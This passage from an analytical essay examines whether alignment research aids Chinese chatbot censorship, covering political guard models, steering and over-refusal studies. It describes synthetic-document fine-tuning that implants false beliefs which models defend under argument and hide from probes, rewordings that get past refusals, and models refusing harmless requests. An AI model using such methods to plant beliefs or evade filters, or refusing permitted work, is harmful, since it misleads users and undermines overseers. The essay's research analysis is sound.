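Developers can also use written rules to train a filter. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a list of forbidden and permitted content about chemical weapons. The list forbade purifying a restricted chemical, for instance, and permitted explaining high-school chemistry. A model without safety training then wrote questions and answers of both kinds. The researchers expanded this set by translating and paraphrasing the examples and adding known jailbreaks, then fine-tuned two classifiers on the results. One classifier checks users' questions, and the other scores the chatbot's answer after every token.

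In automated tests, the classifiers raised the share of jailbreak attempts that the system refused from 14% to over 95%. Refusals in ordinary use rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running costs rose by 23.7%. An earlier prototype had withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by people competing for prizes of up to $15,000, but it refused far too many harmless requests.

A censor would find listing what to permit the most useful part. Sharma and colleagues call it essential for limiting needless refusals. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a free classifier, also has rules that permit journalism and historical and legal discussion of dangerous subjects. A Chinese company could write permitted categories for the 13 topics on which its chatbot must answer questions, then generate thousands of examples that are only just permitted.

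But chemistry is easier to classify than political speech. An expert can say whether a step helps to make a nerve agent, and the answer will be the same next year. There is no such test for "harm to the nation's image", so a classifier trained on generated examples of it would learn the generating model's interpretation, which may not match what officials mean.

### How well do Chinese guard models handle politics?

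Alibaba's Qwen3Guard is close to a classifier of this kind, since its developers started from a written safety policy and had models write and label much of the training data. Its political category nominally covers only deliberate falsehoods. But the Qwen Team also tested it on an unpublished set of Chinese questions and answers on politically sensitive subjects, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives these F1 scores:

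| Guard model | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters, strict | 88.6 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion, lenient | 72.3 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion, strict | 84.3 | 89.4 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion | 48.3 | 46.5 |
| Meta's Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 19.8 | 28.0 |
| Flagging everything (calculated) | 75.8 | 66.7 |

The last row shows how a filter that blocked everything would score. It would do quite well, because 61% of the questions and half of the answers were harmful by Alibaba's labels. Qwen3Guard in strict mode clearly beats that score, even at its smallest size. The foreign guards let most of the material through, presumably because their makers didn't design them to detect it.

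The guard also seems to apply a broader rule than the written one. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of filters for Taiwan, found that 18 of 21 harmless prompts flagged by Qwen3Guard were about politics. One asked a chatbot to play Taiwan's president and give a neutral analysis of the war in Ukraine and its implications for relations with China. The sample is small, but a request for neutral analysis is not a deliberate falsehood.

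To train the version that checks text during generation, the Qwen Team had to find where the harm begins in each harmful answer. They had several models continue the answer from every point in it. They marked a point as the start if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a judge model also classified the text so far as unsafe. In use, the guard acts only after two suspicious tokens in a row.

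In about 86% of 813 labelled answers, its first flag fell in the sentence that human annotators had picked. It was slower with written reasoning, detecting the problem within 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 90.9 on the political answers in strict mode, so checking answers as they were generated did not reduce accuracy there.

Later guards follow Chinese rules more openly. *CHILLGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a team mainly at Chinese universities, sorts harmful content into 31 categories that match the national standard's list of risks. The first group is headed "Violations of Core Socialist Values". The team collected 480,000 texts from Weibo, X and Quora and obtained 46,742 real user prompts from institutions running AI services. They used uncensored open models from abroad to turn this material into new forbidden prompts, some disguised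 with homophones or irony. Four Chinese models then voted on whether each prompt was safe, and DeepSeek-V3.2 broke ties.

On the core socialist values group, the 8-billion-parameter guard scored 90.7, against 78.7 for Qwen3Guard in strict mode. It had an advantage because the test questions came from the same process as its training data. It also led on five other sets of Chinese questions, but did worse than Llama Guard 3 on two of three sets of answers.

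Yu and colleagues also measured what each part of the training added. They trained the guard itself by SFT and used preference optimization on a second model, which rewrote prompts to fool the guard. Their own variant of DPO puts more weight on difficult pairs:

| Training of the 8-billion guard | Score on core socialist values | Score on all categories |
|---|---|---|
| Original examples only | 75.6 | 78.9 |
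| Plus rewritten prompts from an untrained model | 82.1 | 84.4 |
| Plus rewritten prompts from a model trained with ordinary DPO | 89.0 | 88.9 |
| Plus rewritten prompts from a model trained with the new variant | 90.7 | 89.8 |

This is unusually direct evidence of how much alignment research can improve a political filter. DPO, now a generic tool, added nearly 7 points on political content, and the new variant of it added less than 2. The variant helped a guard with 1.7 billion parameters much more, beating ordinary DPO by about 10 points overall.

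### When the official line changes

Suppose the government dismisses a minister and wants chatbots to stop discussing him by evening. Someone can add his name to a keyword list in a minute. A rule-derived classifier needs a new rule, new examples and retraining. With Constitutional AI or policy reasoning, the company has to retrain the chatbot itself but does not need to collect new human labels first.

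Guards that take their rules as input don't need retraining when the rules change. Ant Group, the company behind the payment app Alipay, built *SingGuard* (2026) to take a list of plain-language rules along with each conversation. To stop the guard from relying on what it had memorized, the developers trained it on the same content under different rules, so an item that broke one version of a rule could be acceptable under a narrower version or one with an exemption. SingGuard covers politically sensitive content by default, and operators can add or remove rules.

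In a test designed to be difficult, it was right 74% of the time under changed rules, compared with 65% for a general Qwen model of similar size without the special training. For a single name, the keyword list is still faster and more reliable. A written rule is more useful for a change that no list of words can express, such as permission to discuss a policy's drawbacks but not to blame the leadership for them.

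### A rule list and no training

The untrained Qwen model in that comparison is hard to classify under any definition of a constitutional method. A company can put its rules in a general model's prompt and ask the model whether a conversation breaks them, as DeepSeek did with V3 and its eleven standards.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard helps to show how much this gives up. Those open-weight models are versions of OpenAI's general gpt-oss models with extra training in applying whatever policy the user supplies. OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted a decision as correct only if it was right under all of them. The other two columns are F1 scores on sets with simpler instructions:

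| Model | Right under all policies | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (general) | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking (general) | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b (trained to apply policies) | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |

The scores in the first column look worse than they are because a model has to get every policy right. If there were ten policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 93% of the time on each would get all ten right only 48% of the time. Special training raised gpt-oss's score a good deal on that task, but by only two or three points on the others. A stronger general model made up most of the difference without that training. OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than a model reasoning from the policy.

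The prompted model is arguably a constitutional method, because it has a written list of principles and a model applies them in place of human labellers. Step 4 of Constitutional AI is also just a prompt asking a model to choose according to a principle.

Prompting a model to judge text against written principles doesn't change the model. Bai and colleagues contributed a way to train models on such judgements, and Sharma and colleagues tried prompted classifiers before building trained ones. Anyone who can write instructions can set up a prompted classifier in an afternoon.

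The second argument is better for judging what a censor depends on, because prompting a model with rules needs no frontier technique. Anyone who prefers to call such prompting constitutional should accept that at least one constitutional method is no longer at the frontier.

Written principles are attractive mainly because they can cover subjects nobody listed. Gazzetta's *A Chinese AI censors by coordinates, not keywords* argues that DeepSeek's live filter already works by meaning. In November 2025 the newsletter's testers asked DeepSeek hundreds of questions about labour rights in Traditional Chinese. Text about workers' grievances causing "regime collapse" disappeared, while a comparison of social pressure to a simmering soup stayed. The testers concluded that the filter judges how a statement is framed.

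Their examples don't rule out a word list, however. The blocked passages contain phrases such as "regime collapse" and "independent trade unions", and the permitted ones don't. Gazzetta recommends replacing "independent unions" with "collective action" to get an answer through, which is also how one would get around a keyword filter.

### One million dialogues

The choice between these systems is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a service handles one million dialogues, of which 1% (10,000) are forbidden. The error rates here are assumptions:

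- A keyword list catches 70% of forbidden dialogues and flags 5% of permitted ones.
- A model reviewing flagged dialogues confirms 95% of the forbidden ones and wrongly confirms 10% of the permitted ones.
- A trained classifier reading everything catches 95% of forbidden dialogues and blocks 1% of permitted ones.

| System | Forbidden dialogues missed | Permitted dialogues blocked | Dialogues a model must read |
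|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords alone | 3,000 | 49,500 | none |
| Keywords, then a model's review | 3,350 | 4,950 | 56,500 |
| Trained classifier on everything | 500 | 9,900 | 1,000,000 |

With keywords alone, only about one block in eight is correct. Adding a review step removes nine-tenths of the wrongful blocks, but it can't recover the 3,000 forbidden dialogues that contained no listed word, and it lets another 350 through. The classifier misses far fewer forbidden dialogues but blocks twice as many permitted ones as the two-step system, because a 1% error rate on 990,000 permitted dialogues means 9,900 wrongful blocks. The classifier would need an error rate below 0.5% to beat the two-step system on both misses and wrongful blocks.

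Benchmark scores can be misleading. Qwen3Guard's F1 on political answers is 90.4. On a set that is half harmful, that score could mean catching 90.4% of forbidden answers and wrongly flagging 9.6% of permitted ones. A filter with those rates would block about 95,000 permitted dialogues out of the million. The real figure would probably be much lower, since most everyday conversations have nothing to do with politics.

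Developers now often combine the approaches by replacing the keyword list with a lightweight classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system in which a simple probe of the chatbot's internal activity screens every exchange, and heavier classifiers form the second stage. OpenAI also uses small classifiers to decide what to send to its policy-reasoning model. If the lightweight classifier caught 98% of forbidden dialogues and flagged 5% of permitted ones, the same reviewer would read about 59,300 dialogues, and the combined system would miss 690 forbidden ones and wrongly block 4,950 permitted ones. It would catch nearly as many forbidden dialogues as the trained classifier, with half the wrongful blocks.

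### Has anyone trained a compliant chatbot this way?

Alibaba has come close. The Qwen Team used Qwen3Guard as the judge in reinforcement learning on a small chatbot model, Qwen3-4B, and released the result. With one version of the reward, the model earned a point whenever the guard found both its reasoning and its answer safe. With the other, a separate model scored helpfulness, and the program imposed a penalty for refusals and a larger one for unsafe text. They tested on 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, with these results when the model answered without written reasoning:

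| Training | Safe answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Reward for safety only | 100% | 96.6% |
| Reward for safety and helpfulness, penalty for refusing | 98.1% | 5.3% |

A stricter judge rated 86.5% of the last model's answers safe. The written policy influenced this model indirectly, through a guard whose training data other models had largely written and labelled, so the method can reasonably be called constitutional. But the prompts came from a general collection of harmful requests, and the test did not measure political compliance. Alibaba also presented the model as a demonstration of the guard, not as the model behind its public chatbot.

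In its technical report on V3, a model that its public service has used, DeepSeek wrote that it had applied Constitutional AI during development, with V3's own votes on answers as feedback. It reported that the method improved performance on open-ended tasks, but did not attribute V3's political answers to it. V3 also censored far less than R1 in Naseh and colleagues' audit.

The other published accounts are weaker evidence. Huawei and Zhejiang University did not describe the reward they used for DeepSeek-R1-Safe, and China Unicom used SFT alone. Chinese developers have used constitutional methods on chatbot models, but none of these accounts shows that such a method made a chatbot comply with political rules. Companies rarely publish the political part of their training, so one of them may well have used a constitutional method this way without reporting it.

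## Does giving the official line take more than refusing?

A filter can stop a chatbot from giving a forbidden answer, but it can't produce the answer the government prefers. No sensible keyword list would flag the question "What is China's international reputation?", and refusing it would count against the limit on over-refusal. China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 answered it by praising China's renewable energy, foreign investment and poverty reduction, none of which a filter would block. The model mentioned nothing negative, although Pew Research Center polling finds broadly negative (if recently improving) views of China.

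A company could write stock replies to the questions it expects, but users also ask for essays, raise subjects nobody foresaw and argue back. To keep to the government's position in all these cases, a model needs something like a standpoint, and alignment researchers study how to give models values that hold in new situations. This is the best argument that censors need more than simple tools. Its strength depends on how well the models argue the official position, and on whether ordinary fine-tuning could have taught them to.

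### How much steering there is

Small Chinese models can steer heavily. In Frank's tests, Qwen2.5-7B did so in 94% of its Chinese answers. Two people coded the answers separately and mostly agreed on which contained propaganda. But about 22% of Qwen's answers contained factual errors, as did 34% of those from a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

Frank also had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash score answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure official talking points). The 16 questions, all in Chinese, were accusatory or provocative ones on eight subjects. The averages leave out refusals:

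| Model | Released | Refusals (of 16) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |
| GLM-4-9B (Zhipu) | not given | 3 | 1.08 |
| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | not given | 4 | 1.83 |

Frank concludes that steering has replaced refusal as the main form of control in the Qwen family. The Qwen3.5 models are the most slanted in the table, but an audit that counted only refusals would rate them the least censored.

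The evidence for a trend is weak. Refusals rose before they fell. Between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, all four refusals came from Qwen3-8B, but that would happen about 5% of the time even if the two models were equally likely to refuse. Gemini also tagged two of Qwen3.5-9B's 16 answers, both short scripts, as resembling refusals. Steering predates both models, since Qwen2.5-7B already scored 4.33 in 2024. Alibaba may have removed some refusals from models that were already heavily steered.

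Gemini also judges harshly. In a separate set of 96 answers, it classified 43 as evasive in the official manner, and a human agreed about only 14 of them. The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than their scores, because Gemini gave GLM-4-9B nearly the lowest possible score on the same questions, and every model scored about 1 on matching questions about other countries. But the scale measures slant, and a model can score a perfect 5 by repeating a slogan, so that score isn't evidence that the model can defend the official position in an argument.

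All of these models have fewer than 10 billion parameters. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) tested larger ones through a hosting service, using ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese and English. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's self-government and avoid Beijing's stock phrases. Qwen3 Max failed all ten questions in both languages, while Meta's Llama 3.3 passed nine in each. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, did most of the scoring, and others might score the answers differently. Refusals also counted as failures, so we can't tell from a score of zero whether a model argued Beijing's case or refused to discuss it.

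### Template answers from DeepSeek

The official line can be very crude. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, compared versions of DeepSeek's models using data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai. SpeechMap had asked each model 50 sensitive questions about China and used another model to classify the answers as complete, evasive or refused. In Chinese, DeepSeek-V3 gave complete answers 52% of the time in December 2024. That fell to 30% with the first R1 a month later, and to only 2% with its May 2025 update, R1-0528.

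Most of the other responses were evasions rather than refusals. R1-0528 often gave what the China Media Project calls template responses, which read like statements by a Party representative. Its answer about territorial disputes in the South China Sea began with the assertion that China's claims were well grounded in history and law. The original R1's answer had covered the disputes in detail while nudging the reader towards the official view.

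So DeepSeek's steering became stricter and less skilful. The earlier R1 is closer to what a sophisticated censor would want, because a reader might not notice the slant. The steering was obvious in the updated model, which even gave a stock reply about not commenting on other countries' domestic affairs when asked in Chinese about Donald Trump's quarrel with Harvard University.

The experiment with ten stock answers about Taiwan showed that a company can teach a model such formulas with very few examples. R1-0528 is therefore good evidence that DeepSeek tightened political control, but not that it used an advanced method. The China Media Project thinks the tightening followed DeepSeek's sudden success and the spread of its models through local government. That explanation fits the timing, but DeepSeek hasn't confirmed it.

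### Qwen's apparent instructions

Qwen's praise for China's reputation is harder to explain as a memorized formula. To investigate why the model gave it, the China Media Project wrote the opening of its reasoning for it. The inserted text began "I need to remember my fine-tuning knowledge about what to say about China" and ended with "1:". Qwen3 completed the list with five instructions, including to keep the answer positive, focus on China's achievements and avoid criticism. It produced the same list each time.

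The researchers then replaced China with the United States, Kenya and Belgium. For these countries the model listed instructions to be neutral and objective. When they asked about China's reputation for human rights, it added an instruction to avoid direct references to Western countries or their standards.

This comparison shows that Qwen3 treats China differently, but the list may not record any rules used in training. The inserted sentence stated that the model had been fine-tuned on what to say about China and that a numbered list came next. A model trained only on examples of flattering answers could complete that sentence by describing the pattern in them, without having seen a written rule. Since a model trained on written principles might produce the same list, we can't tell from the lists whether Qwen3 was trained with a constitutional method or plain SFT. The China Media Project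 also notes that the technique is still being tested.

Tailoring the message to different audiences would be a stronger sign of sophistication. China Media Project's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* (2025) reports a possible example in Qwen3-Omni, a model that accepts spoken questions. Researchers asked it whether negative international opinion about China was a national security risk. When asked in Chinese and Danish, it discussed the question from several angles, though it still recommended that the state manage public opinion. When asked in English, it gave a template response that blamed such opinion on misinformation, misunderstanding or smears. The researchers suggest that regulators and Alibaba may treat English speakers as a priority audience.

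Ko reached a similar conclusion about Taiwan, mainly because DeepSeek's chat model passed five questions in Chinese and only one in English. But the first test used one question, asked three times in each language, and Ko's gap is only four questions. If four results differed between the languages at random, all four would be passes in the same language one time in eight.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. R1-0528 was much more open in English than in Chinese, and six of the eight models Frank compared answered factually in English but refused or steered in Chinese. Zhipu's GLM-Z1-9B gave detailed, accurate answers to all 32 of his English questions but refused to discuss some of the same subjects in Chinese. Differences between languages may simply reflect which examples a company happened to have in each.

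### Refusing to help people organize

Refusals can also look sophisticated if they closely follow a government's priorities. Liu and colleagues therefore tested whether chatbots, like China's social media censors, object more to collective action than to criticism.

They wrote 216 political requests about 18 subjects, such as pensions, elections and online speech. Each subject came in matched versions. The user either wanted to organize other people, for example in a petition or a strike, or wanted to research and write alone. The user either supported the government's policy or opposed it, and lived in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. In English, the four Chinese models refused these shares:

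| Request | Supports the government | Opposes the government |
|---|---|---|
| Research and write alone | 23.6% | 41.7% |
| Organize other people | 53.7% | 65.7% |

Organizing raised refusals by 27 percentage points on average, and opposing the government raised them by 15. The models were more willing to help a lone critic than someone organizing a pro-government rally. Organizing raised refusals by only 8 points on non-political requests, such as a book drive for a library, so organizing alone does not explain most of the increase.

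The models applied this seemingly subtle political judgement crudely where it mattered most, refusing 86% of the requests set in China. Half of those requests involved organizing, so even if the models refused all of that half, they must also have refused about 72% of the requests to research and write alone. A censor who tolerated criticism in order to learn about local problems would not want so many of those refused.

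Liu and colleagues reasoned that if a model's refusals reflected one government's fears, the gap between the two kinds of request should be widest in that government's own country. Judging from the totals, the gap was about as large abroad and in invented places as in China, or larger, partly because refusals in China were already so close to the maximum. Still, the pattern looks more like two rough habits, refusing Chinese politics and refusing to help people mobilize, than a detailed map of what threatens the Chinese government.

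Neither refusing nor giving the official line needs an advanced method. When Liu and colleagues asked four models to classify low-risk criticism, three correctly labelled 95% of it as not mobilizing anyone. A model that can already recognize mobilization can learn from examples to refuse it. Doubao, the fourth model, refused about 85% of the time even to classify requests to organize in China, which suggests a very blunt rule.

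Liu and colleagues consider three explanations for the excess refusals: developers' caution about unclear rules, spillover from safety training on related harms, and the make-up of the training text. Caution is plausible because a company faces penalties for a forbidden answer, while a needless refusal mostly hurts the user. Spillover is also plausible because American models showed a weaker version of the same pattern, refusing 15% of organizing requests and 0.5% of the others. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations or show at which stage of development the refusals arose.

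The models' refusals were also easy to get around. In a separate test on requests for help with authoritarian practices, an automated search tried up to 64 rewordings of each refused request. The four Chinese models then complied with about 75% of the English requests they had first refused, although Liu and colleagues call these results preliminary.

When the researchers repeated the main experiment in Chinese, organizing mattered just as much, but the refusals became less direct. Deflections, such as sending the user to official channels, rose from 2% of political answers in English to 23%. The difference in refusal rates between requests set in China and abroad shrank from 62 points to about 20, and counting deflections as refusals made up only part of that drop. Deflection takes more language skill than a stock apology because the reply has to fit the request. But any chatbot already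 has that skill, so the training only has to teach it where to redirect the user.

### Which training method produces steering?

If a model gives the official line even when run from downloaded weights, training has changed its answers, but this doesn't show which kind of training was responsible. State media in the pretraining text can produce a slant, and so can SFT, preference optimization or a constitutional method.

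Gao and colleagues' results leave little doubt that SFT works when the test questions resemble the training questions, as theirs did. But the argument for advanced methods is mainly about subjects that nobody listed in advance.

The effects of fine-tuning spread surprisingly well to such subjects. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on questions and answers about economics that leaned right or left. The answers were factually defensible and passed OpenAI's moderation. The model's answers shifted in the same direction on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste, while its score on a mathematics test changed by no more than one percentage point. The shift persisted when the researchers mixed in ordinary data, and it also appeared in Google's Gemma 3.

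Graham and colleagues compared this with a simpler method, putting some of the same examples in the prompt. That moved the model in the same direction but not as far. Training therefore had a larger effect than prompting, but it was ordinary fine-tuning on a small dataset.

Controlling how far the training spreads to other topics is harder than making it spread. Some of the model's answers endorsed political violence or claimed a link between race and intelligence, which the training data had not mentioned. A Chinese company that trained a chatbot on patriotic answers might similarly get aggressively nationalist ones, and officials might dislike those as much as criticism.

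Alignment research could help with that, but unevenly. In Qwen2.5-7B, Zhang and colleagues' freezing method cut the unwanted shift on other subjects from 0.63 to 0.27 when the training was about the economy, but only from 0.43 to 0.36 when it was about race. Freezing randomly chosen parts of the model made almost no difference.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training models on liberal and conservative conversations shifted their answers less as questions got further from the trained subjects, though it still affected results on a test of gender bias. A censor using SFT would therefore probably need examples from many areas of politics, which takes more work but doesn't require a different method.

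None of these experiments shows whether plain SFT can make a model defend the official position well through a long argument with a sceptical user. That ability would most plausibly need a better technique. The studies of Chinese models don't show that those models have it either, because the studies measure single answers, and many of the most heavily steered answers are templates.

### Implanting beliefs with synthetic documents

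One recent method does seem to make a model keep its position in an argument. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make models believe false facts, meaning that the models would consistently act as if the facts were true. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on machine-written articles, textbooks and papers that all take the false fact for granted.

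The procedure starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact is true, including the fact's causes and consequences. A language model plans many kinds of documents set in that world, writes them, then criticizes and revises them. The researchers mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to predict the text. They used LoRA, so the training itself was standard.

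They compared this with two simpler approaches. One was a system prompt, the most convincing of 20 written by another model. The other edited a single association inside the network, and it worked poorly. The prompt worked about as well as the documents when the model only had to use the fact in a task. For example, a model given the claim that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F would write 450°F into the code for a smart oven.

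The difference appeared when another model argued against the false fact for four turns. The prompted models often gave it up, while the models trained on documents mostly kept to it and often argued back, citing details from the invented world. Telling these models that they had been trained on something false changed little. Letting a Qwen model reason for longer also made little difference in one test.

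This is the clearest evidence that a research technique can do something that a prompt can't, and it is close to what a censor would want for long conversations. How well it worked depended on the fact:

| Kind of false fact | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training text ends | Indonesia dropped its bid to join the BRICS group | robust, and probes could not tell it from a true fact |
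| Earlier event | a golfer turned down a rival league in 2022 | robust, and probes missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself with methane | mostly robust, but probes could detect it |
| Obvious error | gravity follows an inverse cube law | fragile |

A false account of the Tiananmen massacre would fall somewhere in the middle. It contradicts no law of physics, but a model has usually read far more about the massacre than about a golfer's career. Slocum and colleagues also implanted only isolated facts, and they note that they did not test connected systems of belief or beliefs about values. Much of the official line consists of such beliefs, for example that the Party's leadership is good for China. When Baines and colleagues trained a model on documents about a set of values, a little fine-tuning against those values largely undid the effect.

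But the shared description in Slocum and colleagues' procedure might prevent the incoherence that O'Brien and colleagues suspected in their own machine-written documents.

If the 80,000 documents average 500 tokens each, training a 70-billion-parameter model on them once would take about 47 hours of processor time and cost less than $100, on the assumptions used for the Taiwan experiment. Writing the documents would probably cost more, and someone would have to decide what false version of the world they should describe.

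That decision could be awkward for a Chinese censor. On many subjects the state already has millions of real documents that give a consistent account, and Waight and colleagues found that a few thousand scripted news articles were enough to shift a model's answers. Synthetic documents would add most on subjects that state media largely avoid, such as June 1989. But on those subjects the government prefers silence to a rival account, and a chatbot that confidently described invented events might cause its owners as much trouble as one that told the truth.

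A newer version would make it easier to keep up with changes in the official line. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its fact in a special tag, to make the model treat any new fact in that tag as its own knowledge. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B acted on a new fact without mentioning the tag 9% of the time before this training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after 10,000. A company could in principle put the current official positions in the tag instead of retraining the model whenever they change.

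However, Sutradhar and Roger found that the model gave up these beliefs under pushback more easily than beliefs from training on a single fact. The beliefs were also weaker for events after the model's training text ended, because the model tended to cite the prompt as its source. A censor would most want to put breaking news of this kind in the prompt.

Both teams developed the method for safety work, such as making a model believe that a test is real. Neither paper mentions a censor using it, nor do the training accounts published by Gao and colleagues, China Unicom, and Huawei and Zhejiang University. Gao and colleagues came closest, but they trained on real official texts and on generated questions and answers, not on documents from an invented world. A company could be using the method without disclosing it. But the method isn't needed to explain the steering that researchers have measured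 in Chinese models so far, since the models repeat positions that state media print every day.

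## Would withholding alignment research have weakened censorship?

Chinese companies would probably still have released censored chatbots if nobody had ever published RLHF, DPO or constitutional methods. Those chatbots would have refused more harmless questions, and some might have been released later. This can't be checked directly, but China offers a rough test because companies there ran and censored popular chatbots well before anyone applied RLHF to one.

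### The chatbots of 2017

In March 2017 Tencent added two chatbots to its messaging app QQ. BabyQ came from Turing Robot in Beijing, and XiaoBing came from Microsoft. Users could ask them about things like the weather and horoscopes, according to the BBC's *Chinese chatbots shut down after anti-government posts* (2017).

By August, users were sharing screenshots of the bots' political answers. In one, which Reuters could not verify, a user wrote "Long live the Communist Party!" and BabyQ asked whether such a corrupt and useless system could live long. In another, XiaoBing said its dream was to go to America. Tencent took both bots off QQ. Liu reported in *‘My China Dream is moving to the United States’* that it was unclear whether the government had ordered the removal.

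The bots were still running elsewhere when Reuters tested them on 4 August (Li and Jourdan, 2017, *Chinese chatbots apparently re-educated after political faux pas*). On its developer's website, BabyQ answered repeated questions about whether it liked the Party with "How about we change the topic". It also deflected questions about Taiwan and Liu Xiaobo. On WeChat, Tencent's other messaging app, XiaoBing said it was "too young to understand" Chinese politics.

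Turing Robot didn't explain what it had changed. It may have added a filter or rewritten some stock replies, but either way it didn't need RLHF to make its chatbot refuse the obvious subjects.

CNNMoney's *Microsoft's Chinese chatbot won't talk about Tiananmen or Xi Jinping* (2016) reports that XiaoBing, better known as Xiaoice, was avoiding both subjects nine months before the scandal. Microsoft told Fortune (2016) that it had "implemented filtering on a range of topics". So XiaoBing probably had a filter when it gave the answer about America, unless the QQ version worked differently. A question about someone's dreams contains no obvious word to block, and later training methods could help most with this kind of failure.

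The filtering also made XiaoBing worse at ordinary conversation. When Reuters asked for China's population, it replied, "The nation I most most most deeply love." WeChat later removed XiaoBing too, and the bot's developers responded with what their chief executive called "an enormous filter system", according to Sixth Tone's *The AI Girlfriend Seducing China's Lonely Men*. The filter made the bot "dumber", and many long-time users felt betrayed. The company still claimed 600 million users and raised hundreds of millions of yuan. People may more readily forgive a virtual girlfriend for dodging politics than an assistant they use for work.

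Tencent was filtering QQ by 2004. CECC's *Why Chinese Cyberspace Looks a Bit Thin* (2004), a note from a US government commission, describes a list of about 1,000 blocked words hidden in a program file that came with the app. About 20% concerned Falun Gong, 15% were names of current officials and 10% concerned political rights. The list also blocked the "Three Represents", the official doctrine of the former leader Jiang Zemin, so filters were already catching approved material then.

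For Citizen Lab's *China Chats* (2013), researchers downloaded and decrypted the keyword lists in two other chat programs, TOM-Skype and Sina UC, for more than a year and a half. The lists contained 4,256 keywords in total, according to a second Citizen Lab post. Chinese companies therefore had long experience of filtering chat before large language models appeared, and withholding alignment papers would not have taken that experience away.

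### The case against the research, and Christiano's reply

Yu uses Chinese practice to argue that alignment training has become a tool of state control. In 2024 Yu compared the answers that Chinese models gave on their companies' own platforms with those they gave on Hugging Face, where the companies' filters were less likely to apply. DeepSeek's model followed the Party line in both places. DeepSeek had also set up a 20-person group to write safety tests, with varied wording so that users could not easily trick the model. Yu concluded that targeted training and keyword filters together can make a chatbot reflect Beijing's values. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of alignment training, and Yu mentions DeepSeek's training text as another possible cause.

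Ball and Hackemann warn about alignment methods in general, but they consider written guidelines especially convenient for censors because a company can edit them more easily than it can collect new preference data. They cite a chatbot, announced by China's internet regulator in May 2024, that was based partly on Xi Jinping's 14-point political philosophy. The announcement shows what the government wanted, but not that anyone built the chatbot with a constitutional method.

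Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, give a more general reason to expect this problem. People can carry out a plan through an AI system only if it reliably does what they want, so making it more reliable also makes it more useful to people with bad plans. They conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although alignment without this side effect is possible in principle. They focus on future AI that surpasses humans at virtually every intellectual task, but think the same tradeoff may exist for current systems, with less at stake.

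The best-known reply comes from Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI. *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (2022) treats alignment as a purely technical problem and leaves developers, customers and lawmakers to decide what designers should want from an AI system. On this view, someone who dislikes a chatbot's politics should object to the company's policy or the law behind it. Christiano works on alignment mainly because of a 10–20% risk of an irreversible catastrophe, and warns that a backlash against inoffensive chatbots could harm that work.

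This argument is strong on who is responsible for censorship but weaker on what would have happened without the research. In the comments, Christiano accepts that alignment can "facilitate" uses that people dislike. He also imagines that customers would be "free to use whatever AI they want", but Ball and Hackemann note that Western models are not available in China. In *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*, Casper shares Christiano's worry about a backlash but rejects the idea that work on existential risk can be separated from how companies use AI now.

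Christiano writes that developers have "other crappier ways" to change a model's behaviour, and that these are worse or no better on every count. If he is right, withholding alignment research would have left censors with poorer tools, but they could still have censored chatbots.

### Taking the methods away

How much poorer depends on which methods were missing. The last column here is a judgement based on the experiments described in earlier sections:

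| Never published | What a censor could still use | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional methods | RLHF, DPO and a list of rules in a prompt | more human labelling |
| DPO as well | RLHF with a reward model | simpler, cheaper preference training |
| RLHF as well | SFT, corpus filtering and external filters | fewer needless refusals, better resistance to rewording |

Ablove and colleagues consider alignment alone too unreliable for legal compliance. This is the best reason to think that even the last row would have changed little. If they are right, withholding the research would have removed a layer that companies didn't trust anyway. But an unreliable layer can still be worth having, because a model that avoids most forbidden answers by itself leaves its filter fewer chances to miss one.

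The last row also assumes that SFT can produce a decent chatbot without RLHF. Christiano defended roughly that position in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) and the discussion below it. He argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues. As evidence, he cited the modest difference in quality he saw between two earlier models, text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned with supervised learning, and text-davinci-003, which it had tuned with RLHF.

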